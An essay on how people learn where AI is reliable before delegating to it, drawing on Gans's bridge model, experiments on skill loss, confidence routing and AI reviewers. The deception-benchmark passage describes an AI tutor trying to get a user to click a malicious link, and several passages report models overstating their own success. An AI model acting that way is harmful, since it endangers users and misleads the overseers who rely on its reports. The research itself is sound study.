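An inspector who has tested the tax software can tell the shop owner how often it is wrong. People usually have no such figures for the work they want to delegate, so they have to learn where the AI is reliable by using it. This takes time and leads to some mistakes, and whether it is worth doing depends on how much they would gain from knowing.

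Gans (2026) uses an imaginary bridge in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* to explain the value of knowing where an AI is reliable. The pylons are the things the AI knows, and the planks between them sag more when the pylons are further apart. Spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span beneath her is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

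Suppose she would accept an average of up to 6 metres. The engineer's figure is within that limit, but she should still stay off the bridge. If she could see the pylons, she could use the short spans and avoid the long ones. That is awkward on a real bridge but easy with an AI, because she can do the tasks that fall in the long spans herself.

The walker meets more danger than the engineer's average suggests because the weak parts take up more room. This may be less true of real AI, because developers have good reason to work hardest on the tasks people ask for most. The tasks AI does badly would then be a smaller share of what users ask it to do.

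### Using an AI without knowing its weak spots

In the full model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answers at points scattered randomly along the line and estimates the answers in between. Its coverage, λ, is the average number of these points per unit of length, so the average gap between them is 1/λ. Tasks, like the walker's steps, fall more often in long gaps, so the average gap around a task is 2/λ. Within a gap, the expected squared error averages one sixth of the gap's length. Across all tasks, it therefore averages (2/λ)/6 = 1/(3λ).

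The user's tolerance for error, *q*, is high when the stakes are low or mistakes are easy to fix. She gains 1 − error/*q* from giving the AI a task and 0 from not using it. If she can't tell which tasks are close to a known point, she has to use the AI for all of them or none. Using it for all of them gains her an average of 1 − 1/*R* per task, where *R* is Gans's symbol for 3λ*q*. She should therefore use the AI only if *R* is at least 1.

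For example, if λ is 2, the average error is 1/6. Someone planning a party might have a *q* of 0.5, so *R* is 3 and she gains 0.67 per task. Someone doing her taxes might have a *q* of 0.1, so *R* is 0.6 and she would lose 0.67 per task if she used the same AI for everything.

A user who can see how reliable the AI is on each task uses it only where she expects to gain. By Gans's formulas, the average gains per task are:

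| *R* | Gain if she can't see local reliability | Gain if she can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Knowing where the AI is reliable helps most when *R* is 1, where the AI is only just good enough to use for everything. A user with this knowledge then delegates a little over 60% of her tasks and gains 0.34, while a user without it gains nothing. So an AI that wouldn't benefit a novice can still be useful to someone who knows where it works.

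But when *R* is 5, the knowledge is worth less than 0.001 per task. A user who delegates everything would have done better to keep about three tasks in every 1,000. The AI's errors vary as much as before, relative to their average, but they are small compared with what she can tolerate. In this case a novice can delegate without working out which parts are safe.

She still needs to know that *R* is high. She can judge her own stakes, but somebody has to measure the AI's average reliability on the kind of work she does. She also needs a higher *R* if large errors do disproportionate harm. One version of Gans's model accounts for this by subtracting a multiple of (error/*q*)² from her gain. If the multiple is 1, she should delegate everything only when *R* is at least about 1.9.

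Some AI products offer a slower mode that reasons for longer, which could also reduce the need to know where the AI is weak. Gans assumes that this mode limits the size of the error but reduces the user's gain on each task. If it reduces the gain by 0.2 and keeps the error below 0.3*q*, the user still gains at least 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5 on every task, even if *R* is below 1 without it. Real errors may not have such a limit. An AI that has only the shop owner's receipts can't work out how much of the van's mileage was private, however long it reasons, though it might ask.

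### Why better AI can stay uneven

In Gans's model, a better AI has more known points. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the walker's average span to 3.4 metres, but she still spends 80% of her time on the 4-metre spans. Errors become smaller everywhere, but the gaps between known points vary as much as before relative to their average length. This helps explain why a much improved AI's failures can still surprise the people who use it.

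The unevenness remains because Gans assumes that new points land at random. If developers added them in the middle of the longest gaps, the gaps would even out. With perfectly even spacing, the average error would halve, and the user would need only half as much coverage before she could use the AI for everything. Developers do look for weak spots to fix, and Gemini 3 Pro was less uneven than its predecessor on the two tests that Morris and colleagues compared. The model therefore shows that AI can improve without becoming more even, but it doesn't rule out that progress will even it out.

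For the shop owner, the size of the errors matters more than how evenly they are spread. Better coverage raises *R* even if the pattern of gaps stays the same. If AI keeps improving, she will eventually no longer need to know its weak spots for a task with fixed stakes, although she may also start giving it tasks with higher stakes.

### How quickly people can learn

Until then, she can try to learn where the AI is reliable. Gans treats this as drawing a map. The user tries the AI on a task, sees roughly how well it did, and adjusts her expectations for similar tasks. She may also learn to change a task so that the AI does it well, for example by including a mileage log with the receipts.

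The most efficient approach Gans considers is for the beginner to keep testing the kind of task she is least sure about. After the first few tests, her greatest remaining uncertainty is at most 4*nγ*/*t*, where *t* is the number of tests since then, *n* is the amount of noise in her feedback, and *γ* is the most she could have learned about the map from all her tests. The value of *γ* grows faster when tasks differ in more ways and when reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks.

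If reliability changes very abruptly, his formula implies that halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many tests when tasks differ in one respect, but about 64 times as many when they differ in five. A shop owner who gives the AI the same few kinds of receipt every month could therefore learn its weak spots fairly quickly, while someone who asks it about whatever comes up may never learn them.

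Gans calls this a "speed limit" on learning, but it is actually a limit on how much uncertainty will remain, so it doesn't rule out faster learning. In practice, most people will probably learn more slowly, because they don't run planned tests, and because testing the AI where they are least sure can be dangerous if they rely on the result.

Rare failures also take longer to find. Even if the shop owner could recognise every mistake, she would have to check 29 deductions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake from an AI that gets 10% wrong. If the AI gets 1% wrong, she would have to check 299. So she can quickly discover that an AI is bad at something, but she needs much more experience to establish that it is good enough for high stakes.

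### Tasks that people stop trying

People may stop learning once they have formed an opinion of the AI. Gans imagines a cautious user who delegates only the tasks she is confident the AI does well, and so sees results only for those. When a new version comes out that is better at everything, she never tries it on the tasks she has ruled out, so she doesn't find out that it can now do them. He calls this the "abstention trap".

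The trap is weaker for tasks that resemble the ones she delegates. Suppose she expects the AI to make eight mistakes in 100 invoices, and it makes four. If she thinks results on invoices are half as informative about receipts as about other invoices, and this evidence is as uncertain as her prior opinion, she will expect one fewer mistake in 100 receipts than she did before. That may persuade her to try the AI on some receipts. But if she thinks results on invoices are uninformative about deductions, better results on invoices will never lead her to try the AI on deductions.

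This trap mostly wastes people's time, since they keep doing work that the AI could do. They can escape it with little effort by also giving the AI a task they are doing by hand, without relying on its answer. Gans assumes that a new version never gets worse at anything. If new versions sometimes do get worse, users also have to retest the tasks they already delegate, and continuing to delegate out of habit could do real harm.

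### Errors that never come to light

Gans's user sees how well the AI did on each task she tests. Her impressions are imprecise but right on average, so with enough experience she can correct any mistaken belief about those tasks. A novice often can't correct her mistaken beliefs, because she learns only from the errors that someone notices.

Suppose the AI gets 2% of the shop owner's sums wrong and 10% of her deductions. She checks 100 of each. With a calculator, she finds the two wrong sums, but she can't recognise a wrong deduction, so she finds none. She wrongly concludes that the AI is better at deductions than at addition. If she could recognise every error, finding none in 100 deductions would justify being 95% sure that the error rate was below 3%. Because she can't, checking more deductions would make her more confident without teaching her anything about the error rate.

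An accountant who recognised 80% of wrong deductions would spot about eight in the same 100 and would soon stop delegating deductions to the AI. Skill in a task therefore helps people learn the AI's limits as well as check its work, which supports the original argument. But a novice can learn just as well when errors soon become obvious, as they usually did for the customer support agents. The shop owner might hear about a wrong deduction from the tax office two years later, or not at all, and so has little chance to learn this way.

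People don't always learn from seeing the right answers. Most participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment learned from feedback, but those who labelled photographs didn't. So feedback makes learning possible, but people may also need a simple pattern and a reason to pay attention.

### What practice taught the consultants

People can learn a lot about using AI without learning when it is wrong. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe how 244 BCG consultants used GPT-4 to choose between three brands, the task designed to defeat it. They analysed almost 5,000 exchanges between the consultants and the AI and found three styles of working:

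| How they worked | Share of consultants | What they seem to have learned |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI at every stage ("cyborgs") | 60% | How to work with AI |
| With the AI on selected sub-tasks ("centaurs") | 14% | More about the subject |
| By handing the AI the whole problem ("self-automators") | 27% | Neither |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

Consultants who delegated only selected parts of the task chose the right brand most often. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth between 2013 and 2017, then did the calculation in Excel. That consultant asked the AI a question whose answer is easy to verify and did the analysis themselves. Of the consultants who gave the AI the whole problem, 44% (about 12% of all the consultants) made no changes to its output.

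The consultants who worked with the AI throughout followed many common recommendations, such as breaking the problem into steps, challenging GPT-4's answers and asking it to check its work. Yet Candelon and colleagues found that its confident defence of a wrong answer sometimes convinced them. The consultants had practised getting answers from GPT-4, but they apparently could not find out whether those answers were right before submitting their recommendations. They could easily have learned to write better instructions without learning to distrust the results.

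This is weak evidence about which style to recommend. Only about 34 consultants delegated selectively, and because the consultants chose how to work, those 34 may have been the ones who understood the problem best. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* mentions follow-up interviews, and the findings about learning seem to come from these and the recorded exchanges rather than from a test of skill.

### Losing the skill to notice errors

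If noticing errors takes skill, people who delegate too much to develop that skill will also find it harder to learn where the AI fails. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether this happens to programmers. Their Anthropic trial involved 52 people who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write all the code.

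Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used AI for the task scored 4.15 points lower, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. They also hadn't finished the task significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

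How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal:

| What they asked the AI to do | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
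| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the exact scores mean little. But people who delegated the code could still do well if they then asked how it worked, and they took only a few minutes longer than those who didn't ask. Those who kept asking the AI to find and fix the errors were the slowest and scored lowest.

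Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect on much simpler work. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In two of them, participants solved about a dozen problems with fractions, and some had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the right answers. The researchers then took it away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The third tested reading comprehension, and people who had used AI again did worse without it than those who had never had it. For fractions, the results were:

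| Experiment | Correct without help, after using AI | Correct without help, never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 57% | 74% |
| Second, with a fairer comparison | 71% | 77% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the practice problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before giving anyone the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

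In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they mainly used it to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. All the groups started at a similar level, but people chose how to use the AI, so the difference may have other causes.

The participants who had used AI had practiced less on the harder problems, and some may have lost interest when it was taken away, but they wouldn't have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, and in the first experiment they skipped 20% of the final problems, while the others skipped 11%. Even a temporary loss of patience matters for delegation, because checking the AI's answer often means working through the problem without it.

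### When AI use builds skill

People can also retain what they learn from AI after they stop using it. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They put in less effort while practising, but later wrote better letters without help than people who had practised with web search or received personal feedback from human editors. The examples may have taught them what a good letter looks like, and someone who knows that can also judge a letter written by AI.

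Other results depend on how the AI helps. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it. A version that guided them towards the answer reduced the harm. Kewenig and colleagues mention a study in which students who came up with their own ideas before consulting an AI made the largest gains on a later task without it.

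On the other side, Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but could no longer do it when they lost access. AI hadn't taught them how to do the work, and the same may be true of many people who now use it for tasks outside their occupation.

It is too early to say which effect is more common. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that large usage datasets record what people do with AI but not whether they become more capable without it. Experiments measure skill more directly, but only for small groups and particular tasks. Most of the experiments here also lasted less than an hour, so they can't show the effects of years of use. Still, they suggest that a novice is likely to learn more from asking the AI for explanations, hints or examples than from asking only for answers.

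### Training people to delegate

A novice who doesn't know this could get help from the software. Kewenig and colleagues asked 297 people to write two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working at a large company. For the first brief, about half used a version that made them plan before it wrote anything. It asked about the reader and the purpose, then suggested ways to divide the task and points to consider. Everyone wrote the second brief with an ordinary chatbot.

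Planning improved the first brief, and the benefit carried over to the second. The improvement in an AI judge's scores was only 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4 for the first brief and 0.07 for the second. In scores from human judges, who read a fifth of the briefs, it was 0.44 and 0.43. People who had used the planning version also gave the chatbot clearer and better organised instructions for the second brief. Their instructions scored 14.4 out of 39, compared with 11.1.

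Many people would probably avoid such a tool if they had the choice. Participants who used it spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, while the others spent 16, and they rated the AI as less helpful even though their work was better. Both groups took about 11 minutes on the second brief. On that brief, 40% of all participants pasted at least half of the reminder or description of the task as a prompt.

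Kewenig and colleagues show that people can quickly learn to give an AI better instructions, at least for another task in the same session. They didn't test whether people learned which parts the AI did badly. The AI also suggested how to divide the task, so a novice who accepted its suggestions relied on it for that too.

Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, propose that people sort tasks themselves by what they know. If they can do a task, they can delegate it and check the result. If they know part of it, they can use the AI to help with the rest. Some work, such as ethical reviews, should stay with people. Tasks they can't do at all are labeled "Substitute", and the AI does them.

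This is a sensible way to think about learning, but nobody has tested it, and it protects a novice least on the tasks she can't check, which are the ones she would be handing over. The procedure also depends on people judging their own knowledge accurately, which the estate agents and finance workers didn't do well. Learning about AI in general may not fix that. Tsim and Gutoreva cite research in which people with greater AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, and the short training course at BCG didn't help consultants avoid GPT-4's wrong answer.

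Kellogg, one of the researchers who studied the consultants, has a more promising suggestion. She thinks companies should let new employees experiment with AI and give them feedback on its output, Walsh reports. The feedback would reveal errors the employees couldn't have noticed themselves, so they would learn where the AI is weak in their own kind of work. Telling them to practise without AI might be less effective, since in two pilots for the programming trial, between 25% and 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

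A novice on her own can get some of the same benefit by testing the AI on old work with known answers. If an accountant prepared last year's tax return, the shop owner can give the AI last year's receipts and compare its deductions with the accountant's. She can see that the two lists differ without understanding the rules, and an error does no harm because she has already filed the return. She can also repeat the test when a new version of the AI comes out, including on tasks she had stopped delegating.

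This test depends on the old answers being right, and 30 deductions would reveal common failures but could easily miss rare ones. The new work also has to resemble the old. If the shop owner bought the van this year, she couldn't learn how the AI handles the van's private mileage from comparing last year's deductions.

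## Can the AI, or someone else, decide which parts are safe?

When old returns can't show the shop owner where the AI is weak, she could ask it to flag the parts it might get wrong, have a second AI check its work, or rely on people and companies that know more than she does. Each option still requires some knowledge, though rarely of tax law.

### Letting the AI return what it is unsure about

One method is routing by confidence. The AI splits a task into parts, does each one and rates its confidence in the result. Any part rated below some threshold goes to a person. If this works, the shop owner doesn't have to know which receipts are difficult, because the AI picks them out. In the photograph experiment, a classifier that passed on work this way did far better than people who chose what to delegate.

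*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tried the method on harder material. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split questions that it was unsure about into an average of nine parts each. People without special expertise had to answer every part in which its confidence was below 0.8, which was about a fifth of them. The AI then combined all the answers into a final one. The results on 122 test questions were:

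| Kind of question | Number | AI alone | People alone | Parts routed by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up online | 20 | 30% | 45% | 55% |
| Understanding a long story | 16 | 63% | 38% | 63% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 26% | 28% | 26% |
| Extremely hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 33% | 50% | 8% |
| Spotting a deceptive AI | 17 | 82% | 53% | 0% |
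| All | 122 | 38% | 35% | 30% |

Routing clearly beat the AI alone only on questions that needed several facts from the web. Each fact was a separate part, the AI was unsure about nearly half of them, and a non-expert could look them up. Routing also led to correct answers on two of the extremely hard questions, for much the same reason.

On the deception questions, people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, and routing failed every time because GPT-5-mini split up the wrong task. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and never asked about the tutor's behaviour. An AI could make the same mistake with the shop owner's van by asking for the date and cost of each repair but not about private use. Private use would then be missing from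 the list of parts, so she would see no confidence rating for it.

These results come from few questions and a model that is weak by current standards. But a simpler version of the method, which gave each whole question to either the AI or people, did little better on a larger set of 952 questions. The AI alone got 68.9% right, people got 49.9%, and the best combination got 69.3%. The combination gained a point or two on web searches and graduate-level science and nothing elsewhere. Choosing the right answer whenever either the AI or people had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%.

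Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had no more success with newer models. They tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than using only the human or only the AI, whichever was more accurate overall.

### Why confident errors get through

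Suppose the AI makes 100 decisions about deductions, gets ten wrong, and returns the 20 it is least sure about. If eight of the errors are among those 20, the shop owner can pay an accountant to look at 20 decisions instead of 100, and only two errors get through. But if the AI is as confident when it's wrong as when it's right, the 20 will contain about two errors, the same as if she had picked them at random, and the other eight will get through.

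Routing therefore depends less on whether the AI's confidence is too high than on whether it is lower when the AI is wrong. If an AI reports 90% confidence when it should report 60%, its user can raise the threshold. But no threshold will separate right answers from wrong ones if both get the same ratings. GPT-5-mini had this problem on the deception questions, where its confidence predicted which of its answers were right no better than chance.

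Recent models are generally overconfident, but many have some idea of which tasks they will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming jobs, chosen so that a model could do about half of them. Each job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. All the models kept overestimating their chances, even after failing. Some, including several versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, learned to turn down more jobs and made a profit. The models chose sensibly given their estimates, so the estimates were the main problem.

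Newer models still have this problem. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models computer tasks and, before the models started, asked how likely they were to succeed. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra a much harder test. It listed 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of success. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, its estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved nine.

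Solving nine open problems is impressive, and the way the model chose its problems made overconfidence likely. If it overestimated its chances on some problems and underestimated them on others, the ones where it overestimated were more likely to make the list. But a novice who delegates whatever the AI says it can do chooses tasks the same way.

The model's estimates were still better than guessing. For a random pair of problems, one that it solved and one that it didn't, there is a 71% chance that it had rated the solved one higher, compared with 50% for guessing. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with those 17, but someone who took the high ratings to mean that the problems were safe to delegate would have been wrong about 13 of them.

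Financial documents are closer to the shop owner's problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked leading models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented business records. The models' accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 89.4% when the folder held only the relevant documents, and from 67.5% to 80.5% when it also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, though some of the paper's conclusions depend on how the answers are graded.

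A model's behavior was sometimes more informative than its stated confidence. When searching the full folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was right 88% of the time if it answered within its search budget, but 44% of the time in the roughly 25 cases where it used up the budget and had to answer anyway. The shop owner could learn more from a note that the AI had used up its search budget on the van than from asking how sure it was.

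Some products give no useful signal of which answers are right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on people's own devices. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and did not predict whether an answer was right. About 68% of its answers were confident and wrong.

An AI may also have no special insight into itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in situations such as a user pushing back on an answer. The predictions were only weakly related to the models' actual behaviour, and the models predicted just as well when asked about capable AI agents in general. The study was about behaviour rather than accuracy, but it suggests that what sounds like self-knowledge may be general knowledge about AI.

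To use routing safely, the shop owner needs to know whether the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in her kind of work. Someone else can test that for her, so she doesn't have to keep asking the AI whether to believe what it says about itself. She also needs somebody who can answer the questions the AI returns, because its warning doesn't help if it returns the question about the van and she deducts the full $6,000 herself.

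### Using AI to check AI

A second AI can look for errors that the first one was sure about, but how well this works depends a lot on what the second AI is asked to do. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had AI agents review solutions to 100 software tasks by agents built on the same model. The three models had succeeded on 22% to 35% of the tasks, but as reviewers they estimated the average chance of success at 61% to 77%. They gave 72% of the failed solutions at least a 70% chance of being correct when asked simply whether a solution was right, compared with 45% when asked to find bugs first.

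Anyone can ask an AI to look for mistakes instead of asking whether the work is correct, and the improvement is worth the small effort. But asking this way doesn't always make the reviewer better at telling good work from bad. One of the three models became less confident about everything, including the solutions that worked.

Agreement between several AIs can also mislead. When the three models predicted, before seeing any solution, whether a task would succeed, they all agreed 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they searched for bugs in finished solutions, all three agreed 44% of the time and were right in 38% of those cases. Goldman's point about experts who aren't independent applies here. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini overlapped more with each other than with people's.

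A stronger model makes a better checker. Suvarna and colleagues had a small model attempt each of 100 computer tasks 32 times, then asked models to pick the attempt at each task most likely to have worked. Picking at random would have found a working solution 42% of the time. The small models did so 54% to 55% of the time and GLM-5.2 did so 65% of the time, while a perfect checker would have reached 85%. On one task from a harder set, where only one of the 32 attempts had worked, a small model judged 31 of the 32 successful.

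*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an AI judge that accepts an answer when confident and otherwise passes it on. The paper concludes that confident errors are a reason not to leave important decisions to any automated judge alone. Current models are also overconfident. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models that checked text for false or unsupported claims were 16 and 18 percentage points more confident than they were accurate.

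### When AI helps a person check

The novice could make the final decision herself with an AI's help. Shi and colleagues tested this in the largest study of its kind, with 416 people, 35,613 judgements and 3,957 questions. Some questions were about facts or logic, while others asked whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. People worked either alone or with one of two assistants.

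One assistant used Claude Sonnet to suggest up to three answers, each with a short reason. It put them in random order and hid the model's confidence so that people wouldn't just take the first or most confident one. The other used Gemini to split the question into parts and fill in the answers it was confident about. People could edit those answers and had to supply the rest.

| | Working alone | With Sonnet's suggestions | With Gemini's split into parts |
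|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Correct where Sonnet alone was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Correct where Gemini alone was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. With Sonnet's suggestions, they got about five more questions right in every 100 where Sonnet was right, and about six fewer in every 100 where it was wrong. The suggestions made their answers more like the AI's, which is a problem if their job is to notice the AI's mistakes.

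Showing several options didn't prevent this. In one set of questions about lying models, Sonnet's top answer was sometimes wrong while another on its list was right. In those cases, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. In a set about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own.

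Shi and colleagues don't claim that the assistants caused the whole drop. They counted a question as one the AI got wrong if it answered incorrectly when working alone, and on two sets of questions the AI working alone could search the web while the assistants couldn't. The earlier study found no such drop when people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers. People did much better where the AI was right and about as well as before where it was wrong, though they still took one of its suggestions 61% of the time when it was wrong.

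A novice who is worse at the task than the AI may still be better off following it, but she shouldn't count her agreement as a check on its answer. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it showed them evidence without giving its own verdict. For the van, the AI could show her the rule on private use and leave her to compare it with how she uses the van. She would need to understand the evidence, but she wouldn't have to find it.

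### Buying a service that you can't judge

An accountant could probably answer the question about the van in a few minutes, but the shop owner can't judge an accountant's work much better than she can judge the AI's. This makes accounting, like surgery, close to a credence good. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in 1973. Sellers of such goods can take advantage of buyers by doing too little, doing too much or charging for work they didn't do.

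Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer showed in 2006 that these markets can still work. In their model, similar customers get the service they need if they stay with the expert who diagnoses the problem, and if either that expert is liable for leaving it unsolved or the customers can verify which service they received. Verifying what an expert did is much easier than judging whether it was the right thing to do.

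Suppose an accountant offers a quick review of AI-prepared tax returns, which takes $50 of her time, and a full review, which takes $200. If she charges $80 and $230, she makes $30 on either and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If she charges $80 and $300, she makes $100 on the full review and may recommend it to everyone. With the first set of prices, the shop owner only has to be able to tell which review she got.

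If she can't see even that, she can rely on the accountant's liability instead. Suppose the accountant charges everyone $150, can't turn customers away and has to pay for any error she misses. The accountant will do the quick review when that is enough, because it takes less work. When it isn't, she will do the full one, as long as a missed error would cost her more than the extra work.

With AI, customers should probably worry more that it will do too little work than too much. A company that charges a monthly fee earns the same whether it spends a cent or a dollar on computing for a tax return. It may care about its reputation, but few customers will notice a wrong deduction. Sánchez argues that an AI should trace every claim to the document that supports it. This would show a customer what the AI had looked at, though not whether its conclusion was right. An accountant would notice at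 once if the AI had never looked at a mileage log, but the shop owner would have to know that it needed one.

To buy a review, she needs to know what she is paying for and to recognise a qualified accountant, which a licence makes fairly easy. She also has to give the accountant the right information. An accountant who saw only the receipts and the finished form would have no more information about the van's mileage than the AI had, though a good accountant would ask about it.

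### Who pays for the mistake

The shop owner can learn something about an AI from its warranty that she couldn't find out herself. Suppose one company's tax software makes a $600 mistake in one return out of 100, and another's in one out of ten. If customers discovered every mistake, promising to repay them would cost the first company $6 per return and the second $60. The second company would have to charge more or do without the warranty, so she could compare the products by their prices and terms without knowing any tax law.

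This works less well when errors stay hidden. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, customers can tell whether the problem is still there, as when a driver hears that her car still makes a strange noise. A wrong deduction gives the customer no such sign. If only one mistake in ten comes to light, the warranty costs the better company 60 cents and the worse one $6, which it can easily afford. Legal liability has the same weakness. A company that expects to pay for only one $600 error in ten loses an average of $60 per error, so it has little reason to spend more than $60 to prevent one. A court could make up for this by charging ten times the loss, or a regulator could find more errors by inspecting returns at random.

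The warranty's terms also matter, because it could reasonably exclude mistakes that result from missing information. The AI got the van wrong partly because the shop owner never told it about the private mileage, so under such an exclusion she would bear the loss herself. She needs to know what the warranty covers, what she has to tell the software, and whether the company could pay if thousands of customers claimed at once. Even a good warranty doesn't make the return correct, but it reduces what an error costs her, which may be enough if money is all she stands to lose.

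### Figures for each kind of work

Independent tests could give her some of the same information before anything goes wrong. But a single overall score can mislead her, as Gans (2026) argues in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. An AI does worse in use than on a test when people use it most for the tasks it handles worst. He therefore wants companies to report its performance separately for each category of task, so that users can work out an average for their own mix. Suppose two AIs have these error rates:

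| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting receipts | 1% | 4% |
| Deciding on deductions | 15% | 6% |
| A test that is 80% sorting and 20% deductions | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| The shop owner's work, half of each | 8% | 5% |

The first AI does better on the test, but the second would make fewer mistakes in her work. If she had separate figures for each task, she could also use the first AI for sorting and the second for deductions, which would bring her error rate down to 3.5%.

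*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* provides some evidence that overconfidence depends more on the kind of work than on the choice of AI. Across a group of models built to make such judgements, the set of questions accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for only 15%. A general claim that an AI is rarely overconfident would therefore be little help to the shop owner in judging how overconfident it is about tax.

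Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes a test of factual knowledge that separately measures how often models are right and how often they answer wrongly when they don't know. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of wrong answers when it doesn't know. A novice who can't recognise a wrong answer might reasonably prefer an AI that more often admits it doesn't know.

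To use such figures, she needs to know roughly what her work consists of and which category each part belongs to. That can be hard. If she thinks of the van repairs as sorting, she will look up the 1% figure and conclude that the first AI is safe.

### Matching oversight to the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal by researchers at Google DeepMind, would set the amount of oversight by the nature of each task. Two of the features it considers are how easily someone can check the result and how easily someone can undo it. Drafting an email is reversible, for example, while sending it isn't. The proposal calls for stricter safeguards on irreversible tasks, and for expensive oversight or a highly trusted AI on tasks that are hard to check. For a shop owner, that might mean:

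| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Adding up receipts: delegate it and check the total | Paying an invoice: check the amount before the money leaves |
| Hard to check | Drafting a spending plan: delegate it and treat the result as a draft | Signing a long lease: ask an expert before agreeing |

A novice who doesn't know how to do a task can often still tell whether she can undo it. But an error is reversible in practice only if someone finds it in time. The shop owner can probably amend her tax return after filing it, but she will have no reason to if she never learns the deduction was wrong.

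The proposal is to keep splitting hard-to-check tasks until someone can check every part. This might well work for the van. "How much of the van is deductible?" splits into what the rule is, which an accountant or an official leaflet can answer; what share of the mileage was for business, which the shop owner knows; and a multiplication, which a calculator can do. She knows more about the hardest part of her return than the AI does. But somebody has to think of asking about mileage, and the gardening questions show that an AI can't always be trusted to split a task correctly. The proposal allows a specialist to do the splitting, which would help her if a tax software company had worked out the questions in advance.

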